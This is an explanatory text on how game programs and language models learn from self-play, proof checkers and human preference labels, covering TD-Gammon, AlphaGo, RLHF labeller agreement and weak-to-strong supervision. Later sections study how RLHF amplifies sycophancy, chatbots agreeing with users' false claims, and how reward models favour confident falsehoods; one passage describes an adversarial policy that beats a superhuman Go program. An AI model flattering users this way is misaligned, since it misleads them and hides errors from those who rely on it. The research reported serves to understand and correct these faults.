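In backgammon, two players roll dice and race their pieces in opposite directions, and they can block enemy pieces or send lone ones back to the start. Tesauro reported in *Neurogammon Wins Computer Olympiad* (1989) that Neurogammon, which learned by imitating experts, won all five of its matches at the first Computer Olympiad. But imitation depends on the experts being right, and Tesauro points out in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995) that backgammon experts had abandoned many beliefs they once held almost unanimously.

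### Temporal-difference learning

TD-Gammon's neural network estimates each side's chance of winning from a given position. To choose a move, the program scores the position that each legal move would produce and picks the best. It chooses moves this way for both players. The network starts with random weights, so the program plays its first games at random.

Nobody labels the positions. The program uses temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate towards the one that follows it. If White's estimated chance rises from 50% to 60% a move later, the earlier estimate was probably too low, so the program raises it a little. When the game ends, the program adjusts the last estimate towards the actual result, which is 1 if White won and 0 if Black won. Tesauro, in *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, gives a rule for changing the network's weights that we can write as

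change in weights = α (Pₜ₊₁ − Pₜ) (∇Pₜ + λ∇Pₜ₋₁ + λ²∇Pₜ₋₂ + …)

Here Pₜ is the estimate for position t, and ∇Pₜ is how much that estimate would change with a small increase in each weight. The learning rate α keeps each adjustment small, and λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of each correction also reaches earlier positions. Tesauro used α = 0.1 and λ = 0.7.

Suppose the program stores a separate number for each position instead of using a network. A game passes through three positions, and then White wins.

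| | Difference | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates before the game | | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| After reaching position 2 | +0.10 | 0.510 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| After reaching position 3 | −0.20 | 0.496 | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| After White wins | +0.60 | 0.525 | 0.622 | 0.460 |

At position 3, White's estimated chance of winning falls from 60% to 40%, so the program lowers its estimate for position 2 by 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02 and its estimate for position 1 by 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014. White then wins, so the last difference is 1 − 0.40 = 0.60, and all three estimates rise.

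A backgammon player may win only because of a lucky roll, so the result of a single game is a noisy label. But the dice favour neither side, so their effects roughly cancel over thousands of games. The program's own estimates are also poor labels at first. In principle, results correct the estimates for the last positions, and those estimates then become better labels for the positions just before them. In practice, the learning was less orderly, and the network ended up playing the early part of the game well and the final race badly.

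### The same network trained in two ways

Tesauro also trained identical networks, some on more than 15,000 positions for which a human expert had supplied the move and others through self-play. He gave them only the locations of the pieces as input. He tested each network over 10,000 games against Gammontool, a Sun Microsystems program.

| Player | Games won against Gammontool |
|---|---|
| Human beginners | about 40% |
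| Best network trained on the expert's moves | 59.4% |
| Decent intermediate players | about 60% |
| Neurogammon | 65% |
| Best self-taught network | 66.2% |
| Self-taught network with Neurogammon's extra inputs | 73% |
| Human experts | about 75% |

The best self-taught network also won 55% of 10,000 games against the best expert-trained one. Yet on a separate set of 500 positions, the self-taught networks matched the expert's choice somewhat less often than the expert-trained ones did. Tesauro noted that this test favours the expert-trained networks, because they can learn the expert's consistent mistakes and arbitrary preferences.

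The networks were identical but trained on different amounts of data. The best self-taught network played 200,000 games, typically of 50 to 60 moves each, so it learned from more than 10 million positions. The comparison therefore can't show how much of its advantage came from better labels and how much from more labels.

Tesauro suggests another reason for the advantage. The expert-trained networks copied the expert's blocking style, which often led to complicated positions that they couldn't evaluate. The self-taught networks tended to run and attack, and they at least learned to handle the positions that this style produced. The tests against Gammontool also hid the self-taught networks' weakness in the final race, because Gammontool's method chose the moves for both sides once the race began.

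The self-taught network chose good moves even though its estimates were often wrong by far more than the difference between the best move and the next best. The positions it compared were very similar, so it tended to overrate or underrate all of them by about the same amount, and an error that is equal for every option doesn't change their order.

Tesauro designed Neurogammon's extra inputs by hand to represent ideas that experts use. He built TD-Gammon 1.0 by giving these inputs to a self-taught network. Dawes had similarly recommended that people choose the relevant facts and let a formula combine them.

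In 1991 TD-Gammon lost to three top players by a total of 13 points over 51 games. A later version, which looked a move ahead, lost to the former world champion Bill Robertie by one point over 40 games. According to *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002), the program eventually surpassed the best human players.

TD-Gammon also exposed a mistake that experts shared. For 30 years, almost all of them had played certain opening rolls, such as a 2 and a 1, by "slotting", which means leaving a piece exposed in the hope of quickly building a strong position. A majority vote of experts would therefore have chosen slotting every time. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two back pieces higher. It played out each option many times with different dice, and splitting did better. The program was checking its own recommendation, but a few leading players then tried splitting in tournaments,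 with notable success. By 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared.

### AlphaGo began with human games

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture enemy stones. A program can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible continuations. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo, a program from the AI company Google DeepMind, dealt with this.

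The researchers first trained a network to predict human moves, using 30 million positions from an online Go server. It correctly predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

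AlphaGo used a second network to estimate who was winning. When the researchers trained it on human games, it memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Self-play helped by supplying far more independent examples. When the researchers replaced the human games with 30 million positions, each from a different self-play game, the error was 0.226 on the training data and 0.234 on new data.

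AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015. It still used the original imitation network to suggest moves to examine. The improved copy was a stronger player but was worse at suggesting moves, presumably because people try a wider variety of promising moves.

### AlphaGo Zero and search as a source of labels

DeepMind (2017) wanted to do without human examples because they can be expensive, unreliable or unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the result, AlphaGo Zero. It knew the rules and started from random play. A single network assigns a probability to every legal move and estimates who will win. Training repeats these steps:

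1. The program searches ahead from the current position, exploring 1,600 continuations. It concentrates on moves that the network considers likely and on moves that have led to good positions so far.
2. The network evaluates each new position that the search reaches. The program averages these evaluations to update its opinion of the moves that led there.
3. The program converts the number of times it explored each move into a new set of probabilities. These become the label for the position, and the program uses them to choose its move.
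4. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Every position in the game receives this result as a second label.
5. Training brings the network's move probabilities closer to those from the search, and its estimates closer to the results. The improved network then guides the next searches.

Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. The search finds a strong reply to A, so it explores A 320 times, B 1,200 times and C 80 times. Early in a game, these counts give a label of 20%, 75% and 5%, and training on it makes the network more likely to suggest B.

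Writing p for the network's move probabilities, π for those from the search, v for the estimated result and z for the actual one (+1 for a win, −1 for a loss), training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ

together with a small penalty on large weights. The first part is smallest when the network predicts the winner correctly, and the second when it reproduces the search's probabilities.

The method works because the search chooses better moves than the network does alone. With five seconds per move, the final program was rated 5,185, while the network playing its first choice without search was rated 3,055. A 200-point lead on this scale means winning about 75% of games.

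After training for three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100–0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89–11 against AlphaGo Master. Master used the same learning method but began with human games and kept some hand-designed features, so the two programs differed in more than their starting point.

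For a closer comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design to predict human moves, then tested its predictions on professional games.

| | Trained on human games | Self-taught, 3 days | Self-taught, larger network, 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% | 51.3% |
| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 | 0.180 |

The self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within 24 hours of starting to learn, although it predicted professional moves less well. Grading the two by their agreement with professionals would therefore have favored the weaker player. It is less clear which was better at predicting winners, because the paper's text says the human-trained network was, but its table shows the opposite. The human-trained network had also learned from amateur games, so imitating professionals might have produced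 a stronger opponent.

### Why the programs could label their own games

Both self-taught programs learned partly from their own judgments, which could have reinforced their mistakes. The results of the games prevented much of this, because the rules define a win exactly. If a program overrates a bad move and its opponent exploits the mistake, the program loses, no matter who first recommended the move. A network that grades retinal photographs has no such test, so if it mistakes dust on the lens for disease, nothing in the photograph will correct the error. Language models that learn from their own answers can have the same problem.

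Even in Go, the researchers had to choose the rules carefully. Under the rules people normally use, a game has no well-defined score if it stops before the boundaries between territories are settled, so AlphaGo Zero trained with a version that can score any final position. The researchers also tested each new network over 400 games against the current best, and used it to generate training games only if it won more than 55% of them.

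### Blind spots in self-play

A game exposes a mistake only if the opponent exploits it, and in self-play the opponent has the same weaknesses. Tesauro thought that dice helped TD-Gammon by forcing it into varied positions. He warned that in games without dice, a program might settle into a terrible strategy that works only against itself, as earlier researchers had seen in checkers and Go. AlphaGo Zero's designers added randomness to its choice of moves for this reason. Even so, it was surprisingly slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that people learn early.

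Programs far stronger than any person can still have blind spots. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a leading program that had learned through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs could easily beat the opponent. It got KataGo to form a circular group of stones and then surrounded the group, which KataGo did not defend in time. A person could learn the trick and use it without a computer's help. The rules of Go could always have exposed this mistake, but self-play had rarely, if ever, produced the positions needed to do so.

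### Proofs checked by Lean

Mathematics now has a similar test. Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the axioms and from theorems already proved. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or on what experts expect. A developer can therefore have a model attempt many proofs and train it on the ones that pass, without asking a mathematician to label each attempt.

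*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, November 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof in November 2026 that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations, and no fewer. OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, and a model trained to reproduce their expectation would have given the wrong answer.

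Many AI proofs still lack this check. OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026). About 45% came with code that a computer could check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

Lean also can't check whether a formal statement means what its author intended. For example, it defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, which have no negatives. An author who forgets this can write a statement that differs from the intended theorem, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For the matrix result, someone who understands both the mathematics and the formal language has to confirm that the formal definition of the exponent is the one mathematicians use.

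## Preference labels used to train chatbots

No rulebook or proof checker can decide which of two chatbot replies is more helpful, so developers ask people. The usual way to train a model on their answers is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns from scores instead of from examples to copy. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, describe how researchers at the AI company OpenAI used it to teach language models to summarise posts from the website Reddit:

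1. Labellers read a post and two summaries of it, then chose the better summary. The researchers released about 65,000 of these preference labels.
2. The researchers trained a reward model, which gives any summary a score, so that the summaries people had chosen scored higher than the ones they had rejected.
3. The summarising model wrote new summaries, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring summaries more likely. A penalty kept the summaries from becoming too unlike those the reward model had learned from.

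Labellers preferred summaries from a model trained on human preference labels to summaries written by people 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. Chatbots also learn from preference labels, but the labellers compare replies instead of summaries.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Most reward models rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, and d is the difference r_A − r_B, the probability that a person chooses A is

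P(A) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training adjusts the rewards to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The formula already expects people to be inconsistent when two replies are close. It doesn't expect slips that have nothing to do with closeness, such as clicking the wrong button. If a share ε of all choices flip at random, the probability becomes

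P(A) = (1−ε)σ(d) + ε(1−σ(d)) = ε + (1−2ε)σ(d)

This equation has the same form as the one for yes/no labels with random errors. As long as ε is below one half, the better reply still wins most comparisons, but its lead looks smaller. Suppose 90% of people would choose A if nobody made errors, a lead of 2.2. If 20% of choices flip, only 74% favour A, and a reward model fitted without accounting for the flips gives a lead of 1.05.

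The flips shrink large leads more than small ones. If A leads B by 2.2 and B leads C by 2.2, A leads C by 4.4. After the flips, people's choices imply leads of 1.05, 1.05 and 1.34. No three rewards can produce all of these, because the first two leads add up to 2.10, not 1.34. An ordinary reward model fits a compromise, but one that includes ε in its formula can recover the original leads.

### Predicting the majority better than one labeller

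Suppose 1,000 people each see a different pair of recipes. In every pair, one recipe is complete and the other leaves out a step, and 70% of people would choose the complete one. A reward model fitted to these 1,000 choices scores complete recipes ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher, so it ranks the complete recipe higher in every new pair.

A large crowd would also prefer the complete recipe every time, so the reward model always predicts the majority's choice. A single labeller makes that choice only 70% of the time, and a majority vote of three labellers does so 78% of the time. The reward model also agrees with individual labellers more often (70%) than they agree with each other (58%). But if 70% of people chose the longer recipe even when it was worse, the reward model would learn that preference just as reliably.

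Stiennon and colleagues measured how often their larger reward model agreed with single labellers and with the majority of a panel of at least three.

| Summaries compared | Two labellers | Reward model and one labeller | One labeller and panel | Reward model and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, smaller imitation model | 68.6% | 70.8% | 74.4% | 72.5% |
| Reddit posts, larger imitation model | 70.8% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 77.8% |
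| Reddit posts, larger model after RLHF | 60.4% | 62.3% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| News articles, larger imitation model | 66.9% | 66.5% | 74.5% | 80.0% |

The reward model predicted the panel's choice better than a single labeller did in three of the four sets. However, the standard errors in the last column range from about 4 to 10 percentage points, so these leads could be due to chance.

The researchers had also made their own choices for the first set. The reward model matched those choices 78.0% of the time, a single labeller 77.7% and the panel 84.4%. The reward model, which had learned mostly from pairs with one label each, was about as good as one labeller and worse than a panel. It lacked the advantage it would have in the recipe example, where one obvious feature separates the replies.

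### How often labellers agree

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, labellers picked the best of four texts, so random choices would agree 25% of the time. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, but they agreed with the hired labellers only 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on a sentiment task.

In later projects, labellers compared two outputs at a time, so two labellers guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and dismissed the weakest. Their labellers agreed with each other about 72% of the time. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports 72.6% agreement among the labellers who supplied the training data and 77.3% among a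 separate group. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers.

The higher figures partly reflect whom the companies hired. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that OpenAI tended to turn away applicants for the InstructGPT project who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic chose its workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the AI. None of these rates measures the labellers' accuracy, because some comparisons have no right answer and labellers can share mistakes.

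More recent projects often allow ties, which makes agreement harder. For *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three annotators each chose among four answers. All three agreed on 39% of the examples and all differed on 8%, so any two annotators agreed about 57% of the time on average, compared with 25% if they had guessed at random. For *SHARD* (2026), a method for making models safer, three crowd workers compared the helpfulness of 50 pairs of replies. Their agreement was 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

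Some published datasets can't provide an accurate figure for agreement. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) points out that the creators of HelpSteer3, a large preference dataset, removed examples with high disagreement before releasing it, so agreement calculated from the remaining examples will be too high.

### Why labellers choose the worse reply

The two replies are often nearly equal in quality. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) gives an example of two summaries that each received 11 votes. In one of Stiennon's hard cases, a bride-to-be worries about crying in front of her future mother-in-law while shopping for a dress. Four labellers chose a summary that captured the gist of her post but wrongly said that she doubted whether to try on dresses. Three chose the other summary, which was accurate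 but left out most of her worries.

Comparisons become harder as models improve. Labellers agreed 71% of the time about summaries from the larger imitation model, but only about 60% of the time once RLHF had improved that model. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 65% of the time on hard pairs and about 95% of the time on pairs they discussed. Some of them had probably missed something that a colleague could point out, as with the specks in the retinal photographs, but a confident colleague can also persuade people who were right to change their minds.

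Labellers may also lack the time or knowledge to check a reply. They can see its length and tone immediately, but checking whether it is true can take much longer. Reward models often give too much weight to a reply's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to whether it is correct. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* attributes these faults to labellers' limited time and knowledge.

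A preference for length isn't always a mistake, because a longer summary can cover more. Stiennon and colleagues found that adjusting for length lowered people's preference for the RLHF summaries by about 5 percentage points. People still preferred the larger model's summaries to human-written ones about 65% of the time.

### Confident replies and factual errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested what people's overall ratings measure. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, some written by people and the rest by four language models. One group of crowd workers rated each text's quality from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group checked the same texts for ten kinds of error, such as repetition, irrelevance and false statements.

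A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality rating. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. False statements, and statements that misrepresented the material in the request, had much smaller effects. Harmful content had no measurable effect, but fewer than 1% of the texts contained any.

The error checks had problems too. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed workers a text that answered a different request. Workers correctly marked these texts as irrelevant. They also reported more factual errors in them, even though they had been instructed to judge facts independently of the request. They may have formed a bad impression of the text and judged everything about it more harshly.

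In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or authoritatively, and in simple or complex language. Crowd workers checked 1,500 of these texts for errors. The three researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves, to estimate how many errors the texts really contained.

The workers missed many factual errors, especially in assertive texts. When the models wrote cautiously, the workers thought that the texts had more factual errors than usual, but the researchers found fewer. Cautious texts were often shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The workers' error is systematic, so asking more workers of the same kind would not remove it.

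Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with the overall quality rating. This doesn't prove that a confident tone raises ratings, since good texts may sound more confident. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, was more assertive than another company's model at the same level of quality. They call this only preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness, because the two models differed in many other ways. The researchers' own error checks could be biased too, though the researchers had more time and reason to be careful than the crowd workers.

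### Reward models that reject the human labels

If labellers make this many mistakes, a model might be able to find them. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, tried this on Anthropic-HH, a popular dataset in which people compared replies for helpfulness or harmlessness. They counted how many of eight leading reward models agreed with each label.

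| Reward models that agreed with the label | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 8.0% | 7.1% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.2% | 30.9% | 18.7% |
| 4 to 7 | 36.6% | 38.7% | 37.2% |
| All 8 | 42.4% | 22.3% | 37.1% |

Most of the committee rejected just over a quarter of the labels. To find out why, Yeh and colleagues drew 40 pairs from each row and had three new annotators judge them. Unlike the original labellers, the new annotators could also answer that both replies were good or both were bad, and they explained their choices.

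Many of the labels that contradicted all eight reward models' predictions were plainly wrong. In one example, somebody asks what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original labeller preferred a reply that suggests asking the dog to one that suggests a bed and some toys. Yeh and colleagues examined the labels in this group that a majority of the new annotators also disagreed with, and classed 64% of them as simple mistakes.

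The other disputes had different causes. In many harmlessness pairs, both replies gave harmful advice or missed the point, so the original labellers had to choose arbitrarily. Where the three new annotators disagreed with each other, Yeh and colleagues attributed only 2% of cases to mistakes. Far more often, the annotators had different tastes, cared about different qualities or applied different thresholds. So although a quarter of the labels are disputed, the share that is wrong is probably much smaller.

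Reward models may not judge human labels fairly, because they usually learn from human preferences themselves. A committee of eight cancels mistakes that only one or two of the models make, but not a bias that they share. If the reward models and the original labellers all favour confident replies, they will agree on a confident falsehood, and the error won't show up in the table. If a careful labeller chooses a short, correct reply instead, the committee may reject that label even though it is right.

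The new annotators provide some independent evidence, since they agreed with the original label more often when more of the reward models did. But they judged only 160 pairs, and they may also prefer confident replies.

Yeh and colleagues also used the committee to clean the dataset. They reversed the labels that contradicted all eight reward models' predictions and deleted the harmlessness pairs whose labels matched the predictions of only one to three models. They kept the other disputed labels, which they thought mostly reflected taste. A language model trained on the cleaned labels matched or beat one trained on the originals in 77 of 100 comparisons.

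An AI model, GPT-4o, judged those comparisons, so they don't show that people would prefer the new replies. The model's accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but the two figures appear to come from different test sets, and the second set had also been cleaned. Labels that reward models have made more uniform are easier to predict, whether or not they are more correct. Stiennon and colleagues had found that leaving out unsure labels, or labellers who often disagreed with the researchers, didn't improve their reward model.

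### Model judges compared with human labellers

Many developers now ask a language model to compare replies directly. The fairest test of the model is whether it predicts other people's opinions better than a person does. In *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulated annotator agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth person.

A later model did better on a harder kind of judgment. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowd workers rated 900 replies on how well each supported the user's control over their own decisions. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, OpenAI's o3 had an agreement of 0.58 with the workers' average rating, compared with 0.32 between the average worker and the average of the others. The researchers read some of the replies that o3 and the workers had rated differently and usually sided with o3. They suggest that the workers may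 have known too little about the subject or spent too little time on it.

A model used as a judge does well partly because it is compared with the combined labels of several people. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models generally agree more with the majority of three human coders than with individual coders. Individual people likewise agreed more with the majority of several models than with individual models. Combining labels raised agreement by about the same amount for people (0.08) and models (0.07), as one would expect if both make some random errors.

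Models still judge some kinds of behaviour less well than people do. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) compared people with three recent models at checking chatbot replies for nine kinds of undesirable behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people at least 80% of the time on six of them. On whether a reply flattered the user, two people agreed with each other 90% of the time, but all three models agreed with people much less often. The 90% figure is approximate because it comes from only 20 replies. Even so, a developer who relied on these models to detect flattery would miss some that people notice.

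A model used as a judge can also predict people's labels well by sharing their biases. *AltRA-Test* (2026), a statistical test of whether a model can replace human annotators, therefore includes simulations in which annotators lean towards the same wrong answer.

### Adding random errors on purpose

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how much wrong preference labels harm the trained model. They treated a large reward model's labels as correct, changed between 5% and 50% of them, and trained a smaller language model on the labels. They measured how often the large reward model scored the trained model's text higher than text from the same model before this training.

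Adding 10 percentage points of wrong labels lowered this win rate by less than 10 points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still helped slightly when 45% of the labels were wrong, and did harm only when the labels were completely random.

Random errors should produce this shape. As with yes/no labels, making up for the errors takes only 2.8 times as many labels at a noise rate of 20%, but 25 times as many at 40%. Gao and colleagues kept the number of labels the same, so the labels carried less information as the noise rate rose.

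Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of error: labels flipped at random, flips that were more common between closely matched replies, and random mistakes in the scores of individual replies. All three did similar harm, and they concluded that the amount of noise matters more than its type. But none consistently favoured one kind of reply, as a preference for confident or long replies would, so the conclusion doesn't extend to bias.

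### How training amplifies a bias

Random flips make the better reply's lead look smaller. A shared bias can put the worse reply in the lead, and training then makes that reply more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for sycophancy, which means telling users that they are right when they are wrong. In an idealised version of RLHF, the probability of each reply after training is proportional to

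(its probability before training) × e^(β × reward)

where β measures how strongly training pursues the reward.

Suppose a user says something false. Before training, the chatbot agrees in 30% of its replies and corrects the user in 70%. Labellers choose agreement over a correction 60% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, agreeing replies score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than corrections.

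| Strength of training (β) | Replies that agree with the false claim |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

With strong enough training, a 60–40 preference among labellers makes the chatbot almost certain to agree. Collecting more labels would only measure the preference more precisely. A low temperature made the chess networks choose the most common move even more often, which helped only when that move was good.

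To see how often real reward models have this bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or an unfounded challenge. For each resulting prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, publicly available reward models gave a higher average score to the replies that agreed with the user.

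A language model then wrote several replies to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of replies grew, the chosen reply was sycophantic more often on prompts where the measured bias favored sycophancy, and less often on prompts where the bias was against it. Across all the prompts, the model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the smallest correction is to subtract a penalty from the reward of agreeing replies. In the example above, a penalty of 0.41 would keep agreement at 30%. They didn't train a model this way, and the method needs a reliable detector of replies that agree with a false claim. The bias might also be easier to prevent than to correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it is worst when the person who wrote a prompt also labels the replies, because that person still holds any misconceptions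 expressed in the prompt.

### Disagreement without a mistake

Some disagreements between annotators have no correct answer for a model to recover. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual labels for two datasets that had previously been released with only combined labels. Annotators disagreed more than slightly about which reply was better on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

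The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the likely causes of disagreement, often more than one per pair. The most common was how long or detailed a reply should be, which contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Other causes included formatting and requests that people could read in two ways. Errors in the replies contributed to only 14% and 24%, respectively. These figures depend on the researchers' judgment, and the researchers agreed with each other only moderately about the causes.

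A single reward for each reply can't represent a split in people's preferences. If the Bradley–Terry model gives each of two replies a 50% chance of being preferred, everyone may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer one and half the other. Taking a majority vote before training hides the split, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote produce the same label.

Zhang and colleagues tried to identify divisive pairs by looking for small differences in reward. With standard reward models, this worked slightly worse than chance. They then trained reward models that predict a range of opinion for each reply instead of one number. Given one divisive pair and one on which people agreed, the best of these models identified the divisive pair about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, which is better than chance but still unreliable. On MultiPref, it predicted individual choices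 as accurately as the standard models did.

Model judges' verdicts also don't reflect these disagreements. On MultiPref, a judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on. In another benchmark, Zhang and colleagues found 21 prompts where people would probably disagree about whether a chatbot should comply or refuse. The judge rated compliance higher every time. A developer whose chatbot refused such requests by policy would get a lower score for a choice that many people support.

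Whether a dissenting label is an error also depends on whose preferences the developer wants. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes the InstructGPT researchers as saying that they were training the model on their own preferences, with labellers standing in for them. On that view, a label is wrong whenever the researchers would have chosen differently. If labellers are supposed to represent the public, the same label may be a good one. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that even methods designed for diverse preferences can select one acceptable answer and discard the others.

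### Telling noise, bias and taste apart

Asking the same person twice helps separate noise from real preferences, because people should give the same answer if the preference is real. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for repeated questions in two datasets where people rated text from 0 to 100. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with the same greeting three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two wordings of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor as 100 and 0.

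In the first dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which an annotator gave the same exchange clearly different scores. They attributed 25 of these to people who had no opinion but had to give a number. Another 14 came from people who seemed to form an opinion on the spot, for example about whether a neutral answer about a celebrity was balanced or evasive. The researchers inferred these causes largely from the content, without asking the annotators.

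The inconsistency didn't cancel out, because the less consistent half of the annotators in the second dataset rated requests 13 points less harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The new verdicts aren't necessarily better, since an annotator who rates almost everything 100 will look very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

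Repeating questions also can't reveal a stable bias. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each can answer consistently even though they are judging different things. To find such misunderstandings, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators or comparing how different groups use the same scale.

Developers can also change how they collect and use the labels. Yeh and colleagues recommend letting labellers mark both replies as bad, so that they don't have to invent a preference. They also suggest that labellers recheck a choice when every reward model rejects it. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues propose a training method that accounts for how much labellers disagreed about each pair of replies. This should stop a model from learning a split vote as if it were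 unanimous, but a unanimous vote can still reflect a shared bias.

Detecting a bias that labellers share requires better labels from another source. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each preference label improves or worsens a reward model's performance. If the labels that worsen performance most tend to favour long replies, for example, the labellers probably have a bias towards length. Min and colleagues used the method to detect common biases and to show labellers how to choose more like experts. The method can only be as good as the labels used to measure the reward model's performance, so if the experts also like confident replies, that bias will remain.

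## Strong language models trained by weaker ones

Expert labels can't reveal a bias when the task is too hard for the experts too. For example, if a model writes a million lines of complicated code, people may be unable to tell whether it is safe, so their labels will contain mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model more capable than its labellers would copy such mistakes.

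Testing this with human labellers would require correct answers to questions that people can't answer. Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, therefore used a small language model in place of the people. All their models had already learned from large amounts of text. The researchers then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on one task:

1. They fine-tuned a small model on correct labels for some examples and recorded its predictions for others. This model is the weak supervisor, and its predictions are the weak labels.
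2. They fine-tuned a larger model, the strong student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision.

The largest student was GPT-4, and the smallest model was trained with about one ten-millionth of the computing power. In almost every combination of sizes, the student became more accurate than its supervisor. The researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation.

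### Performance gap recovered

To compare results across tasks, Burns and colleagues calculate the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (score with correct labels − supervisor's score)

A student no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have if trained on correct labels has a PGR of 1. One of the smaller experiments used AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, to supervise two students that had learned to represent images without labels.

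| | AlexNet | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Same student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger student | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 7.6 / 18.3 = 0.42 |
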